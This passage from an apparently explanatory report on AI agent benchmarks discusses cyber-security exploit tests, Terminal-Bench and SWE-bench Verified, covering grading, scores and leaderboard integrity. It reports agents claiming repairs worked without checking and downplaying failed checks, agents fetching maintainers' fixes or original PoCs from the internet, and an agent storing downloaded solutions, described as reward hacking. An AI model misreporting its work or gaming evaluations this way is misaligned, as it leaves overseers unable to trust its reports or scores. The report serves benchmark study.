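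Opus 4.5 is expensive to run, and more than half of its runs hit the $10 limit. On the first 615 tasks, its end-to-end success rate rose from 11.0% with a $5 limit to 19.2% with $10 and 34.1% with no cost limit. With no cost limit, it gained 9 percentage points between 30 and 60 minutes and another 11 between 60 and 90, so the 90-minute limit probably stopped some runs that would have succeeded. Shi and colleagues describe diminishing returns from extra time, but this holds only for the other three models they tested.

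Opus 4.5's success rate also rose, from 34.1% to 41.2%, when it started a second attempt with a summary of its failed run and an explanation of why the checks had failed. Outside a benchmark, someone would have to supply that explanation.

#### A repair for a different bug

Most of the successful repairs fixed a bug other than the recorded one. Only about a third of GPT-5.4's successes also stopped the saved PoC, compared with 41% to 47% for the other models. The rest still count as successes, since the agent didn't know which bug the benchmark had recorded. However, finding any bug in a large project is easier than finding a particular one, because the agent may have several chances. A discovery rate of 65.9% here therefore can't be compared with a CyberGym score.

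The fourth check is an imperfect test of which bug the agent found. An agent could find the recorded bug but repair it so narrowly that the saved PoC still crashes the program by another route. It could also find the recorded bug if it kept looking after its first success, which the test doesn't require.

The agents may also have had more information than the test was meant to give them. Shi and colleagues define the end-to-end test as one without a description of the vulnerability, but in the typical successful run they describe, the agent starts by reading one. Memorization of known bugs is less of a concern. Opus 4.5 did about equally well on bugs disclosed before and after its knowledge cutoff. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 21.7% on bugs disclosed before its cutoff to 13.0% on later ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

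Agents' own reports were less reliable than the checks. In some failed runs, an agent claimed that its repair had worked without ever verifying it, or emphasized its early progress and played down the failed checks. Running the PoC and the tests catches such claims, but it doesn't show whether the agent understood the bug.

### Grading an explanation of the cause

A small share of the successful repairs in CyberGym-E2E only add a check where the program crashed and leave the underlying defect in place. They count as successful because the PoC no longer causes a crash and the project's tests still pass. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend that someone review an agent's repair before using it. For the same reason, a test of root-cause analysis has to grade the explanation as well as the repair, which can be done in at least four ways.

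The easiest way to grade a root-cause analysis is to compare the files or lines it identifies with those the maintainers changed. Two graders using this method would always agree, but they could both be wrong. Shi and colleagues found that many successful repairs addressed the same cause as the maintainers' repair, but in a different place. A strict comparison would reject these repairs, while one that required only the right file would accept an analysis that identified the wrong line out of several thousand.

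An older benchmark, *SEC-bench* (2025), compared symptoms instead, accepting a PoC only if it triggered the expected sanitizer report. This is a reasonable test of whether two inputs cause the same failure, but different defects can produce similar reports.

An expert can read the analysis and judge whether each step leads to the next. Expert review allows for unfamiliar wording and more than one good repair, but it is slow, and an expert who doesn't run the program may accept a fluent but false account. A model can review far more analyses but can make the same mistake, so someone has to measure how often it does, usually by comparing its judgments with those of experts.

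In the more direct causal test, the grader repairs the code identified in the analysis as the cause and runs the PoC again. If the program still crashes, the analysis is wrong or incomplete.

#### An example with birthdays

Suppose a sports club keeps its members' birthdays in a spreadsheet. An import program reads the spreadsheet and stores each birth month as a number, or as 0 if the month is blank. A second program, which prints birthday cards, looks up the name of each month in a list of twelve and crashes when it finds no entry for 0. The PoC is a spreadsheet in which one member's birth month is blank.

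In one analysis, an agent attributes the crash to the card program, which looks up the month without checking it first. The grader changes the card program to skip any member whose month is 0, then runs everything again with the same spreadsheet. The cards print, but a third program, which makes the club's calendar, looks up the same 0 and crashes. The analysis fails the causal test because it identified only where the first crash occurred. Another analysis attributes the crash to the import program, which stored the 0. The grader changes that program to reject blank months, and nothing crashes, so this analysis passes.

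The first analysis failed only because another program used the same number. If the club had no calendar, skipping the 0 in the card program would have stopped the crash, and the wrong analysis would have passed. A repair anywhere between the defect and the crash can stop a given PoC from working. A more careful grader would try several PoCs that use the bad value in different ways, or check whether the stored month was still wrong.

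The result also depends on how good the grader's repair is. A repair that made the import program reject every spreadsheet would stop the crash without showing what caused it, so the grader has to confirm that ordinary spreadsheets still work. A faulty repair could also make a correct analysis fail. The causal test is therefore strongest when combined with the project's own tests and a reading of the argument.

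### SEC-bench Pro and the limits of its grader

The same problem arises when a benchmark asks an agent to trigger a particular bug without telling it exactly where the bug is. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses real vulnerabilities in JavaScript engines, the parts of web browsers that run the code in web pages. The May 2026 version has 183 vulnerabilities, with 103 in V8 (Chrome's engine) and 80 in SpiderMonkey (Firefox's). A later version has 344, including 137 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

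In the later version, each agent has 90 minutes to audit the code and write a PoC, and may not use a fuzzer. It receives the names of the relevant source files, the type of vulnerability and the type of error to expect. The search is therefore more guided than in CyberGym-E2E, and naming the right file would not be evidence of a correct analysis, because the prompt already lists the relevant files.

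On the May version, the best results were 32.0% for V8 and 38.8% for SpiderMonkey. On the later version, GPT-5.5 solved 201 of the 344 tasks (58.4%), including 77.4% of those for Linux, 47.6% for V8 and 44.2% for SpiderMonkey. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap between Linux and the two JavaScript engines to how directly an input can reach a bug. Programs make requests to the kernel through a well-defined set of commands, whereas a web page's code influences many parts of a JavaScript engine only indirectly. GPT-5.5's runs on V8 averaged 21.5 minutes and 200 tool calls.

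Claude Opus 4.6 solved 106 tasks, but 208 of its runs hit the 90-minute time limit. Among the runs that finished, it had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 on all three targets. The tasks it finished in time were probably the easier ones, so this doesn't show that it would have beaten GPT-5.5 with a longer limit. It cost $71.58 per solved task, against $19.23 for GPT-5.5. Safeguards blocked newer Claude models in the researchers' set-up, so the comparison doesn't cover Anthropic's best models of the time.

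#### Three graders compared

The SEC-bench Pro grader runs each PoC on the vulnerable, repaired and latest builds of the program. A model then judges whether the crash matches the target files and the expected type of error, and whether the results from the other two builds suggest that a different bug caused it.

Lee and colleagues compared this judge with two simpler rules. By their own manual review, the six model and scaffold combinations had solved 464 tasks between them. Adding up the paper's results for all six gives these totals:

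| Grader | Successes credited | Wrongly credited | Correct successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash in the vulnerable build | 581 | 117 | 0 |
| Crash before the repair, clean exit after it | 289 | 29 | 204 |
| Model as judge, three builds | 455 | 4 | 13 |

Counting every crash as a success is too generous, because one in five of those successes comes from an unrelated fault. The second rule misses nearly half of the correct answers. It resembles CyberGym's rule but is stricter, because it requires the repaired program to exit cleanly, not just avoid a sanitizer crash. The 204 misses therefore probably overstate how many correct answers CyberGym's rule would miss.

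A more forgiving rule accepted a PoC if either the repaired or the latest build exited cleanly. It still gave credit wrongly in 61 cases, so adding a third build doesn't solve the problem.

Despite the model judge's excellent figures, OpenAI found a problem when it used the public grader to test GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader couldn't accurately determine whether the target files had caused a crash, which limited how high a model could score. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had another agent examine the full trajectory, analyse the cause and check whether repairing the target files would stop the PoC. OpenAI also reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer.

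Both findings could be right. In their manual review, Lee and colleagues rejected a PoC if the crash lay outside the target files, involved the wrong type of error or persisted unchanged after the repair. The judge uses largely the same criteria, so its close agreement with the manual review shows that it applies them well. But the criteria can reject a valid PoC, because a defect in a target file can cause a crash elsewhere. In the sports club example, a grader that looked for a crash in the import program would make this mistake. Repairing the import program would show that the PoC had triggered the right bug.

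The two assessments also used different versions of the benchmark, and the grader may have changed between them. OpenAI gives no error rate for its replacement. The causal test is a better way to decide which bug a PoC triggers, but here an agent carries it out and could misread the code or write a bad repair.

#### Access to answers and permissions

In early runs, the agents could use the internet. Some looked up the maintainers' repair, and one downloaded the original PoC. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks in these runs, compared with 106 when it worked offline.

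Lee and colleagues also changed the permissions, so the difference doesn't measure cheating alone. In the early runs, every PoC ran with full administrator rights, even though an ordinary user can trigger 98 of the Linux bugs. This makes those bugs more serious than ones that only an administrator can trigger. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.5's 73 early successes on the 98 bugs as an ordinary user, 49 no longer worked. The final version gives credit only if the PoC works with the permissions specified for the task.

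### How accurate are written analyses?

SEC-bench Pro asks agents to write a report, but the judge bases its decision on the PoC and the program's output. OpenAI's replacement for the judge doesn't grade the report either. It tests the PoC by repairing the files that the benchmark lists as the target. The same method could grade the agent's explanation if the grader instead repaired the code that the agent identified as the cause.

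In *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) test agents on 371 published high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in many kinds of software. Each finding must state a root cause and its impact, with evidence that connects them. A crash or an error message alone isn't enough. The researchers count separately how often a finding matches the known vulnerability and how often the agent demonstrates a working attack.

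Both rates were low. The best agent, which used the open model GLM-5.1 and audit instructions it had developed over earlier runs, matched 11.3% of the known vulnerabilities and produced 31 working demonstrations (8.4%). OpenAI's commercial Codex Security matched 9.2% but produced only 13 demonstrations (3.5%), which suggests that an agent that can identify a vulnerability may still fail to demonstrate it.

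An agent that correctly explains a different vulnerability in the same project gets no match, and many failures may come from not finding the vulnerability at all, so the 11.3% is not the share of agents' explanations that are correct. To measure explanations directly, a benchmark would give every agent the same crashes with known causes, require an analysis of each, and report the share that pass both a causal test and an expert's reading.

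An internal OpenAI test is similar in one respect, since it also starts with failures that have known causes. It uses 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of 41. With so few tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way. The model must both find and resolve each bug, so the score doesn't measure how often Astra explained the cause correctly. Research code is also very different from a browser, so the result may not carry over to security work.

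### Progress past the crash

Two benchmarks measure how far an agent can get from a known bug towards control of the program. Neither tests discovery, because the agent starts with information about the bug.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8. The agent receives a short description and the maintainers' repair, but no PoC. The benchmark records 16 capabilities in five tiers, rather than a single pass or fail. In the first two tiers, the agent reaches the repaired code and then triggers the bug. In the next two, it gains limited control inside V8's protected memory area and then control beyond it. In the highest tier, it redirects the program and finally runs code of its own choice.

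Automatic checks confirm each capability, with no model as judge. Many of them use random values that change with each check, so an agent can't pass by claiming success or repeating an old answer. The agent also has to succeed in three rounds in a row. Each model had three runs of up to 300 turns per vulnerability, and Lee and Brumley combined the capabilities from all three. The table gives the number of vulnerabilities on which a model reached each stage.

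| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the bug | Limited control | Wider control | Ran its own code | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $203.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $29.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

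Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27 at the crash stage, but the difference is much larger at the later stages, which a benchmark that stopped at the crash would miss. The first column is not very informative, since an agent can find the relevant code by reading the repair. The figures in the second column may also be slightly too low, because some V8 bugs make the engine produce incorrect code without causing a memory error, and neither a sanitizer nor a comparison of crashes detects that.

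The scaffold also affected the results. In OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, GPT-5.5 reached limited control on 20 vulnerabilities instead of 13, and ran its own code on one. The mean cost fell from $51 to $10. Lee and Brumley also tried sending reminders during the run, for instance when an agent had gone 50 turns without submitting anything. With reminders, GPT-5.5 reached limited control on 22 vulnerabilities, but Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8, partly because technical failures ended more of its runs early. Neither change brought another model close to Mythos Preview at the top of the scale.

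#### A perfect score on ExploitBench

OpenAI reports ExploitBench results as a single percentage, based on five attempts at each vulnerability. If any attempt runs the agent's own code, the vulnerability counts as 1. Otherwise, it counts as the number of different capabilities shown across the five attempts, divided by 16. The score is the average over all 41:

score = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₄₁)/41

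A model could therefore score 50% by showing eight capabilities on every vulnerability without taking control. Astra's 100% is easier to interpret, since it means that for every vulnerability, at least one of five attempts succeeded completely. It doesn't measure how often the other attempts failed, and it isn't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 18 out of 41, which came from three attempts in a different set-up.

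The earlier case in which Astra used a bug it remembered shows a weakness in ExploitBench besides the contamination that OpenAI suspects. The check for the highest tier confirms that the agent has control of the program, but not which bug it used. So although the grading is precise and automatic, it leaves the bug unidentified, as a simple crash does.

OpenAI checked for contamination using newer vulnerabilities, dating from June to August 2026. On these, Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol with far fewer output tokens. It also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks. The zero-days make the score harder to interpret as a measure of skill with the vulnerabilities in the tasks, because an agent that finds another way in may not need the one it was given.

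#### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a proof of concept and a description of a bug, and the agent has to use that bug to read a secret value that only unauthorized code could reach. Another agent then reviews the full trajectory and decides whether the attack used the intended bug. There is no partial credit, so an agent that gets most of the way scores the same as one that does nothing.

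The benchmark has 898 tasks: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. With a two-hour limit and the standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13.4%). GPT-5.4 solved 54, and no other model solved more than 15. Success rates fell substantially with the defences on.

Failed runs account for most of the cost. GPT-5.5's successful runs cost $22.99 on average, compared with $34.55 for all its runs. Dividing the cost of the whole benchmark by the number of successes gives about $259 per solved task for GPT-5.5, $423 for GPT-5.4 and $1,300 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 therefore had the lowest cost per solved task, although its runs were the most expensive of the three.

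The time limit probably held some models back. Mythos Preview's runs averaged 102 of the available 120 minutes, although its successful runs averaged only 55. Lee and Brumley object to time limits because these penalize a model whose provider responds slowly. They limit turns instead, but the amount of work in a turn also varies.

OpenAI later used an updated version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks, no internet access, and a limit on tokens but not on time. Astra solved more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer tokens, and the comparison between those two models is fair. A comparison with the 157 tasks that Mythos Preview solved in two hours would reflect the different budgets as well as the different models.

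## Terminal-Bench: tasks on the command line

Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they can do by typing commands, from repairing a web page to training a model, a much wider range of work than the security benchmarks cover. Researchers at Stanford University and the non-profit Laude Institute released the first version, with 80 tasks, in May 2025. According to Terminal-Bench (2025), the best score that month was 43.2%, which Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4. By November 2026, the best agents were solving about two thirds of version 4.0. Comparing the two scores is a poor measure of progress because the later tasks are different and much harder.

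### From instruction to score

Each task has a human-written reference solution and runs in a container, a sealed-off copy of a computer system with its own files and programs, so every agent starts from the same state. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a page by Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the project, explains that the tests check the container's final state. An agent can take any route and make any number of mistakes, as long as the final result is right.

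In the curve-fitting task from the Terminal-Bench launch post, the agent announced a sanity check, and someone who read only its messages might have believed that it had checked its results. The tests examine only the numbers it returned, so the announcement could not help it pass.

The test harness, Harbor, starts the containers, runs the agent and then runs the tests. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, explain that developers had found testing in containers slow and wanted to run thousands of containers at once in the cloud. Harbor can run any agent that a developer can install in a container. Developers can also use it to train agents.

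Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold, sends keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open for the whole run, as *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* describes. A program the agent starts can therefore keep running while the model generates its next keystrokes.

Each attempt also has a time limit, which in version 4.0 is eight hours for every task. The maintainers first ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than the tasks needed, then chose limits that would not affect the scores. Earlier limits were sometimes too tight even for a correct solution, but the maintainers report that frontier models now rarely or never run out of time.

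### The faults in version 2.0

Merrill and Shaw replaced version 1.0 because agents were improving and some of its tasks were unreliable. One task required the agent to download a YouTube video, but YouTube kept changing its defences against automated downloads, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next.

Version 2.0 had 89 tasks in 16 categories. People and language models both checked the tasks, and Snorkel AI says the aim was to keep frontier models below 50%. In their ICLR 2026 paper on this version, Merrill, Shaw and colleagues reported that frontier agents scored below 65%. Newer agents soon scored higher. GPT-5.4 reached 76% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

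Despite the checks, 28 of the 89 tasks turned out to have faults. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found them with automated tests and a language model as judge, and the project released the repaired tasks as version 2.1. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes three kinds of fault:

- Nine tasks depended on something on the internet that had since changed.
- Eight allowed too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid solution to finish reliably.
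- In others, the instruction and the tests disagreed. One instruction asked for a database query in PostgreSQL, while the tests expected Spark SQL, a different dialect.

Buchanan and colleagues calculate that, on the repaired tasks, 28.8% of the tokens in failed version 2.0 attempts went on work that proved solvable in version 2.1. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, gained the most from the repairs, at 12.1 points. Every task in version 2.1 has now been solved.

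Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents on versions 2.0 and 2.1 and found nearly the same order on both, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). The broad ranking therefore seems stable, but close comparisons may not be. Opus 4.6 scored 4.9 points higher in Terminus 2 than in Claude Code on version 2.0, but 6.3 points higher in Claude Code on version 2.1. Anyone who used the older scores to choose a scaffold for this model might have picked the wrong one.

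### Scaffold or model?

Version 2.1 is better than most benchmarks for comparing scaffolds, because many models have been tested both in their developers' own scaffolds and in Terminus 2. The figures for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 come from Snorkel AI, and the rest come from Terminal-Bench's July 2026 leaderboard, for which a project member ran the tests.

| Model | Developer's scaffold | Terminus 2 | Difference (points) |
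|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.1% | 36.9% | +29.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 54.8% | +22.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.1% | 63.8% | +6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

With Terminus 2 as the scaffold, scores range from 36.9% to 80.4% depending on the model. But the scaffold can matter more than the difference between two models. GPT-5.4 mini in Codex CLI beat the full GPT-5.4 in Terminus 2 by 11 points. On CyberGym, by contrast, changing the scaffold moved GPT-4.1's score by only about two points.

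The improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 also depends on the scaffold. It is 6 points in Codex CLI and 23 in Terminus 2. Perhaps GPT-5.4 relied on familiar tools, while GPT-5.5 was better at working with only a terminal. Or the two scaffolds may have made the model reason for different lengths of time. *Terminal-Bench*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns that some scaffolds set or adjust a model's reasoning effort in ways that an evaluator can't correct or even see.

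Gemini 3 Pro scored higher in Terminus 2 than in Google's own scaffold, so a developer's scaffold is not always the best one for its model. Epoch AI's leaderboard lists each model only with its best-scoring scaffold. This is a sensible way to estimate what a model can do, but it favours models whose scores more teams have tried to improve.

### Answers hidden in the scaffold

A scaffold can also inflate a score by giving the model the answers or changing the rules. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes several cases.

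OpenBlock changed the time limits when it submitted its agent, OB-1, to the version 1.0 leaderboard. Terminal-Bench's *Submitting to the Leaderboard* requires the default limits, but OpenBlock said it hadn't known that changing them was cheating. It reran the test with the correct limits, and OB-1 again scored highest, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025). OpenBlock had also stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program file. The maintainers removed OB-1 from the leaderboard for this, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.

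Another company, QuantFlow, copied each task's tests into the container when it installed its agent, Pilot. QuantFlow said this happened by accident when it adapted its own testing code. The maintainers removed Pilot but invited the company to resubmit it.

The third agent, ForgeCode, begins each task by writing itself a file of notes. In several attempts it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the notes. The maintainers changed those results to zero.

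Terminal-Bench distinguishes cheating, in which the submitter alters the benchmark or supplies information about particular tasks, from reward hacking, in which the model itself exploits a loophole, usually by finding a solution online. Under the new rules, submitters must provide trajectories for all successful attempts, and a judge model checks them for reward hacking. An attempt that involves reward hacking scores zero, but if the submitter cheated, the whole submission is removed.

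Downloaded solutions should be fairly easy to spot in the trajectories, since the agent has to run a command to get them, but an answer hidden in the agent's own program may leave no trace there. The maintainers still rely partly on other users to detect cheating afterward.

### What changed between versions

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
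| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks, more checking, Harbor |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New tasks, separate container for the tests |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, about 20 revised, eight-hour limit |
| 4.1 | By November 2026 | 66 | Same tasks, updated tests |

Version 3.0 changed the benchmark the most. Its tasks span seven fields, and agents have to produce files such as music scores, mechanical designs and formal proofs. When an attempt ends, Harbor copies those files into a second container and runs the tests there. This gives the agent much less opportunity to interfere with the tests, and it lets the maintainers regrade the saved files if they later correct a test. Before accepting a task, reviewers also try it with an agent that attempts to cheat.

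Agents can still use the internet, but the maintainers tell them not to look for solutions or hints. Terminal-Bench calls this instruction "surprisingly effective", though version 4.0 still dropped two tasks whose solutions were public.

Scores fell sharply with the new tasks in version 3.0. Fable 5 went from 83.8% on version 2.1 to 33.8%, and Opus 4.8 from 78.9% to 21.1%. The gap between the two models grew from 4.9 points to 12.7 because the older tasks had become too easy to separate them well. The order of models also changed in places, with Grok 4.5 just ahead of Opus 4.8 on version 2.1 but more than three points behind it on 3.0.

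The move to version 4.0 also changed the scores, though it looks minor by comparison. Fable 5 rose from 34.1% to 44.5% in the results listed in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Removing eight tasks can't account for all of this. A score of 34.1% on 74 tasks means about 25 solved tasks. Even if Fable 5 had always failed the eight that were dropped, 25 out of 66 would be only 38%. The other six points must come from the repairs, the longer time limit, different settings or chance. Sonnet 5's score fell from 14.6% on Terminal-Bench's version 3.0 chart to 12.4% on version 4.0, so no simple formula can convert old scores into new ones.

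The maintainers now number versions by what developers need to do with old results. If the first number changes, the tasks or conditions have changed, and developers need to run the agents again. If the second changes, as in version 4.1, they only need to regrade the saved results. If the third changes, the old scores still hold. Shaw (2026), in *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, recommends that developers cite the exact version with any score.

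### Close scores on version 4.0

In Snorkel AI's October 2026 copy of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 64.8%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 61.8%. GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 58.2%. Anthropic reports 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 57.9% for Astra.

The newest independent results, from late November, are in *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest, at 67.2%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. The company had earlier measured the original GPT-6 Astra at 60%.

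Each of the 66 tasks is worth about 1.5 percentage points, so the three figures for GPT-6 Astra (57.9%, 58.2% and 60%) differ by less than a task and a half, and there is no reason to think any of them is wrong. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon in November is also little more than one task.

Opus 5.5's lead over Astra is larger, at 6.6 points on the leaderboard and 8.5 in Anthropic's figures. The leaderboard lists margins of 3.1 points for Opus 5.5 and 2.8 for Astra, which combine to about 4 points for the difference. If these are 95% margins, Opus 5.5 is probably better at these tasks. But the margins cover only the variation between repeated runs. As an estimate of performance on similar work, a score of 60% on 66 tasks has a 95% range of about 12 points either way, by the standard-error formula.

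That range overstates the uncertainty about the lead, because both models attempted the same tasks. Still, the lead is only four or five tasks. Suppose the two models had different results on 12 tasks, with Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and Astra on four. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly 40% of the time. The leaderboard is weak evidence that Opus 5.5 would also lead on a new set of tasks.

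The choice of evaluator can matter just as much. Snorkel AI later listed Kimi K3.1 Pro at 60.9% on version 4.0, 6.3 points below Artificial Analysis's figure. That gap is nearly as large as Opus 5.5's lead over Astra. The tasks were the same, and the gap is larger than the usual variation between runs, so I expect a difference in scaffold or settings to explain most of it.

Some improvements are too large for these doubts to matter. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports 50.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, compared with 21.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra, the model it replaced. That is a gain of about 19 tasks in four months.

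A system named Copilot Fusion leads version 4.1 with 71.2%, and Opus 5.5 scored 65.8%. Its score on the same 66 tasks was one point lower with the old tests.

### How long the runs are

An attempt can last up to eight hours, but frontier models hardly ever reach that limit, so steps and tokens are better measures of length. Terminal-Bench's chart of every attempt by four models on version 3.0 extends to 1,250 steps and 800,000 output tokens. Attempts of several hundred steps are long by this field's standards, although the benchmark also includes shorter ones.

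On the same chart, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had nearly equal scores, but Sol took more steps and used fewer tokens.

For version 4.0, Snorkel AI gives the total tokens and cost of each model's evaluation. Terminal-Bench's instructions call for five attempts per task, or 330 in all, so dividing the totals by 330 gives a rough average:

| Model | Score | Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
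| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | 24 million | $14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | 4.5 million | $10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.2% | 4.5 million | $2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.4% | 65 million | $29 |

Most of these tokens are probably text that the model reread at each turn, since attempts on version 3.0 produced far fewer output tokens. A long run can also mean that the model is stuck. Sonnet 5 used the most tokens of any model on the leaderboard and had one of the lowest scores, and it sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit.

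Terminal-Bench tasks are substantial, but an average attempt is much smaller than the longest runs in other tests. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's simulated company network cost more than ten times as much as the average Opus 5.5 attempt on Terminal-Bench. The overall Terminal-Bench score also combines short and long tasks, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has improved at the long ones. Success rates grouped by task length would be more informative.

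Even a high score on the long tasks might not predict how well a model does ordinary work. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which presents a competing benchmark, objects that the tasks in such tests often differ from what developers do in a terminal. Terminal-Bench-Science, a related benchmark with 70 tasks, partly addresses this objection by using researchers' own work, such as tracking cell divisions in a time-lapse video. The best model solved 30.0% of the tasks when the benchmark was released in August 2026, according to Terminal-Bench-Science. By October, Snorkel AI listed GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%.

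## SWE-bench Verified: repairing reported bugs

SWE-bench gives an agent a code base and a user's bug report, and the agent has to change the code to fix the bug. The reports and the reference repairs come from real projects. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these tasks that software developers checked in 2024, and for about two years it was a standard measure of coding agents. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks when the benchmark was released, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April 2026. Most of the repairs are short, though, and some of the tests reject correct repairs.

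### From a bug report to a task

GitHub is a website where developers store code and work on it together. Users report a bug or ask for a new feature by opening an "issue". A developer with a solution submits a "pull request", a proposed set of changes that the maintainers merge into the code base if they accept it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) turned pairs of issues and pull requests into tasks.

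The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, drawn from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. Each task comes from a pull request that the maintainers merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. At least one test also had to fail before the repair and pass after it.

One task concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. According to the issue, Django's login function queries the database even when the visitor has given no username. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, but not the tests. When the agent has finished, the test harness applies the agent's changes and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For this bug, one could try to log in without a username and count the database queries. The pass-to-pass tests, which might cover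 ordinary logins, passed before the repair and must still pass. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

The average issue in the original set is 195 words long. The average code base has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, and the average repair edits 33 lines. As in CyberGym, much of the work is finding the right place in the code.

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee a good repair. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that the harness runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so an agent can break something elsewhere without losing credit. Four maintainers reviewed agents' repairs for METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) and would not have merged many of those that passed. The maintainers came from three of the 12 projects in Verified, and those three supply 95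 of its 500 tasks.

### The 2024 review

The original tests could also be too strict. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that a function ignores one of its settings. The maintainers responded by retiring the setting. Their test checks for a warning whose exact wording does not appear in the issue, so an agent that made the setting work would fail.

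OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid repair. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. After also excluding tasks with a few other faults, OpenAI had removed 68.3% of the tasks, and it chose the benchmark's 500 tasks from the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that this strict rule probably discarded some good tasks.

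GPT-4o's score doubled from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which explains some of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the review had removed tasks that nobody could pass.

### Mostly short repairs

The reviewers also estimated how long each repair would take an experienced engineer. OpenAI published the number of tasks at the two ends of the scale. Brand and Denain add the number over four hours and the average size of the repairs. The other counts can be calculated by subtraction.

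| Estimated time | Tasks | Share of the set | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 39.2% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 51.8% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8.4% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0.6% | – |

An agent could therefore score 91% without solving any task longer than an hour, and being far better at longer tasks could add at most nine points. There are this few long tasks even though OpenAI included as many of them as it could and filled the remaining places at random.

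The times are estimates and may be too low. Brand and Denain cite a check by METR in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to repair four bugs from the group with the shortest estimates. Four bugs are too few to correct the whole table, and the engineers may not have known the projects. The number of changed lines doesn't reliably indicate how long a repair takes either, because a small fix can take hours to find.

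The set is narrow in other ways. All the code is Python, nearly half of the tasks come from Django, and five projects supply more than 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain cite a classification in which 87% of the issues are bug fixes and 9% ask for a new feature. A high score is good evidence that an agent can repair clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects, but much weaker evidence that it can do other work. Models specially trained for SWE-bench did poorly on CyberGym.

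### From 2% to 94%

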